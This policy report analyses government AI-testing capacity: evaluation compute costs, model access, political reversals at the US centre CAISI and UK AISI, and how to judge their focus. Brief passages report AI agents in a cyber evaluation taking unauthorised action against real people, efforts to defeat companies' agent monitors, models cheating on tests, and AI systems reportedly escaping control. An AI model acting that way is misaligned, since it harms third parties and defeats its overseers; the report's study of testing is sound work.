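This total is probably low, because it treats a median as an average and some of the prices are for older models. A full campaign would also test biology and chemistry, safeguards, sabotage and the ability to act without human control. If each of those four areas cost as much to test as cyber, the total would be about $38,000.

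Evaluators also have to try different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. Repeating the campaign with three scaffolds brings the cost to about $115,000, a reasonable central estimate for late 2026.

The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. A full campaign for each would cost $1.7 million a year, about 2 per cent of the institute's 2025-26 budget. CAISI could afford fewer campaigns. IFP's 8 per cent share for compute would give it about $1 million from a $15 million budget, enough for about nine.

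Staff cost more than compute in these tests. In the earlier example, ten people working for six weeks would cost about $467,000 at IFP's rate, four times the cost of the campaign's compute. The gap is wider for building the tests. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. If five people worked on it throughout, their time cost about $730,000, compared with $2,016 for the 12 runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

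### Where the compute comes from

Britain's public AI Research Resource consists mainly of the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so 1 per cent of its time for a year is about 477,000 chip-hours, worth $1.4 million at $3 per chip-hour. UK AISI has priority access, which shortens its wait for computing time.

The US Energy Department allocates most of the time on its largest supercomputers for open science through yearly competitions. Researchers who publish their results pay nothing. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, combines time on public machines with credits from companies, and researchers apply project by project. Both arrangements suit studies planned a year ahead better than tests of a model that arrives about a week before its launch. The Energy Department can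 also run classified work on its machines, which makes it a natural partner for testing models' weapons-related capabilities.

The EU's AI factories are support centres built around supercomputers that the EU and its member states jointly fund. They offer free computing time, with priority for start-ups and small companies. The EU controls part of this time, so the Commission could reserve some for the AI Office, but that would leave less for the companies the factories are meant to help.

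Public supercomputers can run a closed frontier model only if its developer provides the weights (the model's parameters). They are therefore useful for open-weight models, fine-tuning and original research, but do little to help test the newest American models. A forecaster who counts a new national supercomputer as testing capacity will overestimate how many frontier models the state can examine.

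Commercial cloud is faster to obtain, and customers can pay by the hour or reserve chips for longer at a discount. In *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology told suppliers that it planned to buy about £214 million of cloud capacity to extend the Research Resource. At $3 per chip-hour, that would provide about as much computing power as running Isambard-AI continuously for two years. This was only a planned purchase, however, and many researchers will share whatever the government buys. The largest cloud companies are also not fully independent of the firms under test, since Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

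Companies also give compute away as credits. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI funds outside safety research. Split across the project's first 60 grants, the credits would give each team about four chips for a year. If Amazon stopped offering them, UK AISI's own tests would not be affected.

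### The Biosecurity Lab's credits

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab depends far more heavily on gifts. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash.

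Up to two-thirds of the lab's resources would therefore come in a form that it can spend only with the donors. The companies also set the prices used to value the gift. If serving a model costs a company a third of its list price, £100 million in credits costs that company about £33 million.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, and its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office has not asked the lab to test its donors' models, so the gift creates no direct conflict of interest. An indirect conflict is likely, because ministers who want to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen will naturally ask the lab's scientists, whose research may depend on the company that built the model.

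The lab has few alternatives for the most demanding work. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and £100 million of public money would not buy much if it had to cover scientists, laboratories and tokens at list price. Open-weight models are a partial substitute. UK AISI found that the best ones trailed closed models by four to seven months in its cyber tests, but it did not measure the gap in biology. A model half a year behind may be good enough for a vaccine project that lasts years.

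The same argument is much weaker for a body that tests the donors. At $168 a run, £100 million would pay for about 800,000 attempts at Zero Energy, and UK AISI's yearly programme of campaigns costs an estimated $1.7 million. A testing body can afford its own tokens and should pay for them, because the small saving from donations doesn't justify appearing dependent on the companies it tests. It still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and it cannot buy that access elsewhere.

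British bodies' access also depends on the US government. Another export order like the one that took Mythos and Fable offline in June 2026 could suddenly make Anthropic's share of the lab's credits unusable, even if the company wanted to honour its promise.

### Kinds of model access

The most basic access is a customer account. It needs no special agreement, but the company's safeguards are switched on and access starts only at release. Early access lets testers find problems while the company can still fix them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI's tests lasted four days in mid-November 2026 and ended about a week before launch, according to Constantin. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days back to back, so the institute must have run several copies of the range at once. A body with the same access but less engineering capacity would have finished only a few runs.

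Testers learn more from a model without safeguards, because refusals can hide what it can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. Such tests need strong containment. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it later tightened the security of its testing systems. A company has good reason to refuse such access to a body that cannot contain the model.

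Access to internals lets researchers study a model's weights and internal activity, for example to look for signs that it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers can do this with open-weight models without permission, but companies rarely offer such access to their best closed models. Companies sometimes give access to their own systems instead. UK AISI, for example, has tried to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI agents.

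Most of this access is voluntary. UK AISI's posts describe partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes also covered sharing access to models. CAISI has its own agreements, and the NSA-led framework gives American agencies a separate route to early access.

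One agency's access does not guarantee another's. IFP reports that CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already run the model ten times on a cyber range called The Last Ones, and Mythos completed the whole attack in three of those attempts. The older Opus models cost about $85 a run on that range, so CISA could have paid for a similar test even at several times that price, but it lacked permission to use the model. Forecasters should therefore record access separately for each agency, including how many days before or after release it began.

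Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Commission can do this when a company's documents do not settle whether the company is following the rules, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Scientific Panel. It can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

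This power is most useful against a company that will not cooperate. It is less useful for early testing, because the Act mainly covers models already on the EU market and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Act also does not expressly entitle the Commission to a version without safeguards, so the Commission might have to argue for one in court. The AI safety unit had 38 people in July 2026, so it would need to choose its cases carefully.

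### Projecting compute and access

Compute needs can be projected from the cost of a campaign:

future cost = present cost × growth in tokens per task × change in price per token × change in number of attempts

In data from its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a human would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. If tasks become ten times longer in a year, as METR's trend implies, each will need five to ten times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1). *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, also finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time.

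Other changes lower the cost of testing. Prices per token fall, though less for the newest models, which governments test. Evaluators can also run fewer attempts, and UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its result is precise enough. If the price per token and the number of attempts each halved every year, the cost of a campaign would still grow by a factor of 1.25 to 2.5 a year, from $115,000 in late 2026 to between $180,000 and $720,000 in late 2028. Twenty campaigns a year would then cost $3.6 million to $14.4 million. The low end fits within the roughly $5.7 million that IFP's equipped centre would spend on compute, but the high end is about two and a half times that amount.

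Access is harder to project because it can end in a day. It is best to estimate the yearly chance that a company stops giving it. OpenAI and Anthropic both let UK AISI test models before release in late 2024, and both were still working with it in 2026. That is about four company-years without a visible break. The rule of succession, which adds one imagined break and one imagined success so that a short record does not imply certainty, gives a yearly risk of

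(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 17 per cent

This is probably too high, because companies get useful test results and some political goodwill in return. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that both companies still give the institute early access at the end of 2028 is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, but an American order restricting exports could end both arrangements at once, and a British law requiring access could secure both.

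### Which resource runs out first

Testing capacity depends on whichever of compute, access and staff is scarcest, and the answer differs by type of test.

| Type of test | Typical compute cost | Access needed | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and short tasks | $50 to $3,300 per model | Customer account | Staff to write good tests |
| Long agent tests | About $115,000 per full campaign | Early, with safeguards off | Access before release, then staff |
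| Hosting open-weight models | About $35,000 a month | None | Staff |
| Fine-tuning, open-weight model | About $230,000 for ten variants | None | Compute and staff |
| Fine-tuning, closed model | Similar, on the company's chips | The company's cooperation | Access |
| Original safety research | $1 million or more per study | Mostly open-weight models | Compute |

Suppose a centre has $1 million for compute, 15 evaluators and early access to six models a year. Its compute budget would pay for eight full campaigns and its staff could finish 11, but it can test only six models before release. Doubling the compute budget would not add any pre-release tests. If new agreements raised the number of available models to 12, compute would limit the centre to eight campaigns, and about $265,000 more would allow all 11 that its staff could finish.

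## Allowing for political reversals

The forecasts so far assume that governments will keep wanting the capacity they have paid for. A political reversal is a decision by elected leaders or their appointees that takes away some of that capacity. They can cut a budget, dismiss staff, withdraw a power, replace a leader or stop a body from publishing.

### The reversals of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above a set size, as *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* explains. Revoking it ended the government's main power to require disclosure from frontier developers. The US AI Safety Institute survived because its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and did not depend on the order.

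The institute lost influence abroad but kept its funding. In February the administration left it out of the Paris AI summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had resigned days earlier.

That month, news outlets warned that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees, but in March it dismissed roughly 70. Axios reported that the institute had narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. New federal employees usually serve a year or two on probation, when they are easiest to dismiss, so a new agency is more vulnerable to such cuts than an old one.

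The government also lost two of its best-known technology teams. Trump housed DOGE in the US Digital Service, and about 60 of the service's staff lost their jobs or resigned in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 that built software for other agencies. Neither team tested frontier models, so these losses did not directly reduce oversight capacity. But both knew how to bring engineers into government, and nine months later the Tech Force set out to recruit 1,000 people with similar skills.

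By contrast, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI new tasks. One was to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of censorship and Communist Party messaging in Chinese models, as quoted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China (Khanna (2026)). The plan provided no funding, and the centre's next appropriation stayed at $10 million.

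The European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI in February 2025. In November it proposed to simplify the AI Act and to delay its rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. Supporters argued that companies could not comply until the technical standards were ready, while critics saw a concession to industry. The proposal was barely a reversal for frontier oversight, however, because it kept the rules on general-purpose models and would have given the EU AI Office more systems to supervise. The office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026.

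| Event in 2025 | Money | Staff | Powers | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order revoked, January | No change | No change | Reporting duty ended | Fell |
| Absence from Paris, February | No change | Director had just left | No change | Fell abroad |
| Dismissals and closed technology teams, February to March | No cut to the institute | About 70 fewer at NIST, 150 fewer elsewhere | No change | Little change |
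| AI Action Plan, July | No change | No change | More tasks, no new powers | Rose |
| EU proposals, November | No change | 53 more hires planned | High-risk rules delayed, wider role for the office | Mixed |

The money column is nearly empty. Axios suggested in May 2025 that the resources going to NIST would show how much the administration cared about AI safety. But the centre's own appropriation stayed the same while its powers, tasks and influence all changed, so tracking its funding would have missed those changes.

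### The American centre in 2026

The pattern continued in April 2026, when Collin Burns lost his job as CAISI director after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's account that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the company over military use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, citing people familiar with the matter who said that Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. The Post's version is more plausible, because the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

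The centre's access to models grew within weeks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The Commerce Department then deleted the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) also described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. CyberScoop reported that later in May Trump postponed an order on testing hours before he was due to sign it. On 2 June he signed a version with a shorter review period.

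A week later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports of its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal. They were worried about models helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

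The halt was less complete than the headlines suggested. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. CAISI appears to have published no similar assessment of a new American model. Senator Budd had asked the White House to let CAISI publish in a letter sent on 30 June, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect but does not prove it.

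Even for Chinese models, the centre published less than before. Khanna cites reports that its latest evaluations left out censorship and propaganda, the subject the Action Plan had directed it to study. In late November the centre's NIST home page still showed the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its news. A question written in June on whether CAISI would publish "any model assessment" by the end of July would have resolved as yes. A question about American models, which matters more for oversight of frontier companies, would probably have resolved as no.

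Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Khanna's letter treats both departures as removals by the White House, but the evidence of removal is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only on 30 June, took over as acting head. On 8 November, 16 weeks after Fall resigned, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said the centre still had no permanent leader.

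In October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Reuters, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary had invited the two men in about April to help manage the centre, according to the same report. The White House may therefore have helped run CAISI for about six months before the public knew, so a forecaster cannot assume that such a change began when it was first reported.

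The Associated Press reported that critics of the move fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because a body can gain influence while the public sees less of its work. The critics have better evidence on openness, since Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials behind the June halt.

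A testing body that relies on one sympathetic official can lose its influence when that person changes jobs. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that one of Trump's main AI advisers, David Sacks, had already moved to an advisory council and that another, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who did not usually handle AI, had become important because she took the Treasury Secretary's worries about Mythos seriously.

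### Why Britain's institute fared better

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded UK AISI in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and it survived the change to Andy Burnham's government in 2026. That government broke up the institute's parent department in July, then gave the institute another £120 million in October. The institute also replaced its senior leaders in 2026, with no sign that ministers had forced them out.

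The AI Security Institute also kept publishing. In July 2026 it released its own results for Chinese open-weight models, as CAISI did, and in the autumn it released results for OpenAI's newest models.

One explanation for this is that both main British parties can claim the institute as their own achievement, whereas American Republicans inherited a centre that Biden had created. Another is that the British government had no public quarrel with a company its institute was testing, while the American government was fighting with Anthropic. These explanations are hard to separate because the comparison covers only two countries. The institute's lack of legal powers can't explain the difference, because CAISI had none either.

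Britain has had setbacks as well. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not passed them. The 2025 spending plan cut the institute's budget by 9 per cent.

### Separate forecasts for money and authority

The American centre's budget changes slowly, but one official can stop a publication or replace a director in an afternoon. Forecasting the budget therefore does little to predict whether anyone will hear the centre's findings.

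The British Treasury can move just as fast, and in 2026 it changed UK AISI's funding far more than the institute's authority changed. Funding and authority need separate forecasts in both countries, but in Britain funding is likely to be the more volatile of the two.

Past cases give a rough yearly chance of reversal. A reversal is a political decision that either cuts a body's annual budget by at least a fifth (money) or removes a legal power, a leader or the freedom to publish (authority). Several linked decisions in one year count once. The American and British bodies have each existed for about three years and the EU AI Office for two and a half, which gives 8.5 body-years. The table applies the rule of succession to these cases, as in the earlier estimate for model access.

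| Type of reversal | Cases | Body-years | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, all three bodies | 0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| Authority, all three bodies | 2 | 8.5 | 29% |
| Authority, American centre | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Authority, UK AISI and EU AI Office | 0 | 5.5 | 13% |

The combined figure of 29 per cent is the least useful, because both cases happened in one country under one president. The separate figures are based on very little evidence. If every true rate was equally likely beforehand, the 90 per cent range is 25 to 90 per cent for the American centre and 1 to 37 per cent for the other two bodies.

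The American estimate also depends on what counts as a reversal. Someone who thinks that the July reports made the halt trivial, and that a new administration may choose its own director, would not count 2026, and the estimate would fall to 40 per cent. The end of the centre's technology loan also cut its income by about a third, but this does not count as a reversal because the loan was always going to run out.

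A reasonable working estimate for the chance of another loss of authority is 50 per cent a year for the American centre until the presidential term ends in January 2029, and 10 per cent a year for each of the other two. At those rates, the American centre has a 25 per cent chance (0.5²) of avoiding another loss in 2027 and 2028, while UK AISI has an 81 per cent chance (0.9²).

Combining money and authority too early would hide the result most readers care about. The chance that Congress gives the centre more than $20 million for fiscal 2027 is about 28 per cent. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the centre publishes an assessment of a new American model by the end of 2027. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 8 per cent. If getting the money raised the chance of publication to 50 per cent, because the same lawmakers insisted on both, the chance of both would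 be 14 per cent.

### Growth in bursts

Political decisions can also add capacity suddenly. Charlie Bullock expects policy to move in bursts, a pattern he calls "punctuated equilibria", borrowing the idea from Caleb Watney of Coefficient Giving. If Bullock is right, a smooth growth rate will overstate capacity in most years and badly understate it after a shock.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was a good test of Bullock's view, and the rapid policy change that followed fits it well. Before the announcement, the Trump administration had mostly favoured fast innovation over guardrails. Within three months, the Commerce Department had signed three testing agreements and restricted two models, Trump had signed an order on testing, and a House committee had voted unanimously to put CAISI into law.

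The money did not come, however, and much of the new authority went to other agencies. The June order gave them classified testing, and a week later CAISI lost its freedom to publish. The usual advice to keep a small body running so that it can grow in a crisis assumes that politicians will choose that body, but after Mythos they mostly chose others.

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).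 Neither the safeguards nor the Sanders-Casar proposal became law before the November elections. In Britain, where the Treasury could act alone, UK AISI received its £120 million in October.

It is too early to conclude that the American burst has failed. Congress created NASA about 10 months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and the Department of Homeland Security 14 months after the September 11 attacks. It passed accounting reforms eight months after Enron's bankruptcy and banking reforms 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The same delays, counted from April 2026, would put a major AI law between December 2026 and February 2028.

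These examples are all shocks that led to a law, so they don't show how often shocks lead to laws. The theft of about 147 million Americans' data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 caused great alarm, but Congress did not pass a general privacy law in the years that followed.

A forecaster can split the chance of a burst into two parts:

chance of a large increase = chance of a serious shock × chance that the shock brings money to this body

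Assuming 35 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second gives 7 per cent, the same as the chance given earlier for a $60 million appropriation. The budget forecast therefore already includes a burst, and adding another would count it twice. If a serious incident occurs, the first term becomes 100 per cent and the forecast should rise only to 20 per cent. The second term should be higher for UK AISI, which has already received new money after a shock.

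### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their most immediate gain is the power to investigate. Khanna, as a member of the minority, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for answers by 1 September but could not compel them. A committee with a Democratic majority can subpoena the order that stopped CAISI's reports, or call Burns and Fall to testify.

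Democrats will also write the first drafts of spending bills, so the centre's appropriation is more likely to rise. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. He also keeps control of the centre's leadership, its reporting line and what it may publish, which are the things that changed most in 2026.

A deal on wider AI legislation is possible but difficult. Transformer reported that the Great American AI Act had almost no chance of passing in the old Congress because most Democrats found its provision overriding state AI laws too broad. The new majority could drop that provision, but Republicans would then have less reason to support the bill and Trump would have less reason to sign it.

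AI oversight also risks becoming a partisan cause. CAISI's legislation has had support from both parties, and a Republican senator asked for its reports to resume. If Democrats use hearings on the centre mainly to attack the president, its Republican supporters may find it harder to defend. Although more scrutiny makes another removal politically damaging, more hostility increases the temptation. It is sensible to leave the 50 per cent estimate unchanged until the new committees have met.

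### How far laws and multi-year money protect a body

The House Science Committee's bill would give CAISI a basis in law, which Transformer argues would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The overnight closure of 18F supports this argument, because that team existed only by administrative decision. CAISI also currently lacks a basis in law, although it has survived so far.

A law that creates an oversight body may not protect its staffing. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to judge new weapons independently. The office still exists, as the law requires, but the law did not specify how many staff it needed, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 46 posts, about half its previous size. Government auditors later found that the reorganisation had "reduced DOT&E's capacity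 to oversee" testing, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

CISA also has its own statute, but it has lost a third of its staff. It has also lost nearly all its senior career officials and has had no Senate-confirmed leader under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million.

Fixed terms offer little more protection. The American Institute of Physics reported that the administration fired the members of the National Science Foundation's board despite their six-year terms. The foundation has also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, but here too most of the funding survived, because Congress rejected the White House's proposal to halve the budget for fiscal 2026.

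A law would therefore protect the American centre mainly against abolition. If the yearly chance of abolition is now 5 per cent, a law might reduce it to 1 or 2 per cent. It would do much less to prevent a loss of authority, unless Congress wrote specific duties into it. For example, if the law required the centre to publish an unclassified summary within 60 days of each test, a quiet instruction to stop publishing would break the law. Officials could still classify most of the findings, but they would have to defend doing so.

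A law can also limit a body's growth. Roll Call reported that the committee's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. If the cap becomes law, it could prevent the centre from using a later funding increase to hire more of these experts.

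Multi-year money helps in a different way, by limiting when a president can let funds expire unspent. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to act, and the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it. A five-year appropriation would be safe from this tactic until its last few months, though officials could still spend it slowly.

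In Britain, a plan that runs to 2029-30 lets managers offer longer contracts, but ministers can reopen it in the 2027 spending review. The EU AI Office has the firmest legal protection of the three because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states, though this protects only the office's powers and not its staff numbers.

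## Judging whether capacity serves catastrophic-risk work or competitiveness

A testing body's purpose can change while its money, staff and powers stay the same. An engineer who measures how well AI models break into computer networks can use the results to warn ministers about a new American model or to show that Chinese models are months behind. The budget and headcount would be the same in both cases, so anyone forecasting capacity also needs to forecast what it will be used for.

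Catastrophic-risk work means testing for, studying or reducing very large harms, such as AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control. Competitiveness work helps a country's own AI companies or measures the country's lead over rivals. Some work does both, so a single piece of evidence rarely shows which purpose government capacity serves.

### Four kinds of evidence

The forecaster starts with the odds that most of a body's technical work in the coming year will concern catastrophic risk, then multiplies those odds when evidence supports that outcome and divides them when evidence points to competitiveness. The table gives the largest multiplier for each kind of evidence.

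| Evidence | What to record | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Name and mandate | Tasks that ministers added and dropped | 1.25 |
| Published work | Number of publications on each subject, and whose models they cover | 2 |
| Division of staff and money | Posts and budgets by purpose | 3 |
| Decisions that findings changed | What officials did differently, and how clearly the findings caused it | 5 |

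Weak evidence gets a smaller multiplier, and mixed or missing evidence leaves the odds unchanged. The numbers are judgements, but their order has reasons behind it. A minister can rename an organisation in one speech. Publications take months of work, though officials may hold back the most important ones. Funding one purpose takes money from another, and a minister who acts on a finding will be blamed if it is wrong.

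The forecaster should record separately whether the catastrophic-risk work includes loss of control, because a body that tested only for weapons and hacking could still score well.

### What the renamings changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement named biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as subjects, but not loss of control. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the change as narrowing the institute's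 focus to cybersecurity and crime.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said the new name better reflected what the team had "always focussed on". The institute's earlier output supports this, since none of the 25 posts on AISI's blog from before the renaming has bias or free speech as its main subject, judging by titles and summaries. Twenty-five days after the renaming, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. The renaming therefore dropped subjects the institute had hardly published on, and the institute kept loss of control in its work even though the announcement had left it out.

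The American renaming of June 2025 changed more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI six tasks. These still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but added work on "the state of international AI competition" and on ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The centre would also assess "adversary" systems for back doors and foreign influence. None of the six tasks mentions bias or loss of control. In the same statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

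The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, made clear that the adversary was China. NIST presented its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a response to the plan.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to enforce national security standards and not to let them limit companies. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group ARI, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The institute's list of tasks supports both readings, since it kept the weapons tests and added work on competition.

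The 2026 renaming left the centre's mandate almost unchanged. The mandate NIST published for CAISSI has the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a small edit about which parts of NIST the centre works with. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The mandate includes no task of studying how to control such systems, although the new name might suggest one. Officials use "superintelligence" for AI of any kind. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the Homeland Security Secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights.

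A mandate deserves more weight once it appears in contracts. OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces the announcement of CAISI's three testing agreements of May 2026. According to the announcement, the centre had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. But the agreements also provide for pre-release tests, which are among the most useful tools for catching catastrophic risks.

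### What the two bodies published

The British sample is the 72 posts on UK AISI's blog from the renaming to 26 October 2026. The American sample has 20 items since June 2025. Fifteen come from NIST's news list for the centre and three from the CAISI research blog. The other two are the announcement of the May 2026 agreements and DualChem, Scale's chemistry test from October 2026. The announcement is missing from the news list, which shows that an official list can omit awkward items.

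Each item has one code, based on its title and summary. An assessment of a Chinese model is coded "foreign models" even if it measures hacking.

| Subject | UK AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 17 | 0 |
| Cyber | 7 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 2 | 1 |
| Foreign models | 2 | 5 |
| Standards and shared practices | 3 | 4 |
| Safeguards, model security and crime | 9 | 2 |
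| Influence on people and society | 8 | 0 |
| Testing methods and tools | 13 | 4 |
| Partnerships, reviews and other | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 72 | 20 |

UK AISI's published work on loss of control grew after the institute removed "safety" from its name. Loss of control is its largest subject, accounting for 24 per cent of its posts. Before the renaming, only one of its 25 posts was clearly about loss of control, or three under a generous reading. Part of the rise reflects the institute's age, because many of its early posts announced partnerships and progress.

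The American centre's figure of zero for loss-of-control work is less certain. Two of its research posts concern models that cheat on tests, and a document from autumn 2026 recommends ways to prepare for incidents while training and evaluating models. Counting all three as loss of control would raise the centre's share to 15 per cent. The same rule would reclassify one British post on cheating and raise the institute's share to 25 per cent, narrowing the gap to 10 percentage points.

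All five of the centre's assessments since June 2025 cover Chinese models: a group of DeepSeek models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In late 2024, under its old name, the centre worked with UK AISI to publish joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but it has listed no assessment of an American model since. Over the same period, five of UK AISI's posts were mainly about an American model, and two covered Chinese ones.

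However, an assessment of a Chinese model can also be catastrophic-risk work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched the overall abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind the American models in overall ability and four in hacking. Officials concerned with competition can use these numbers to measure America's lead, but the numbers also show officials concerned with catastrophe how soon anyone will be able to download an ability that only a few companies have today. NIST addresses both concerns in its summary, charting the best American and Chinese models over time and warning that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

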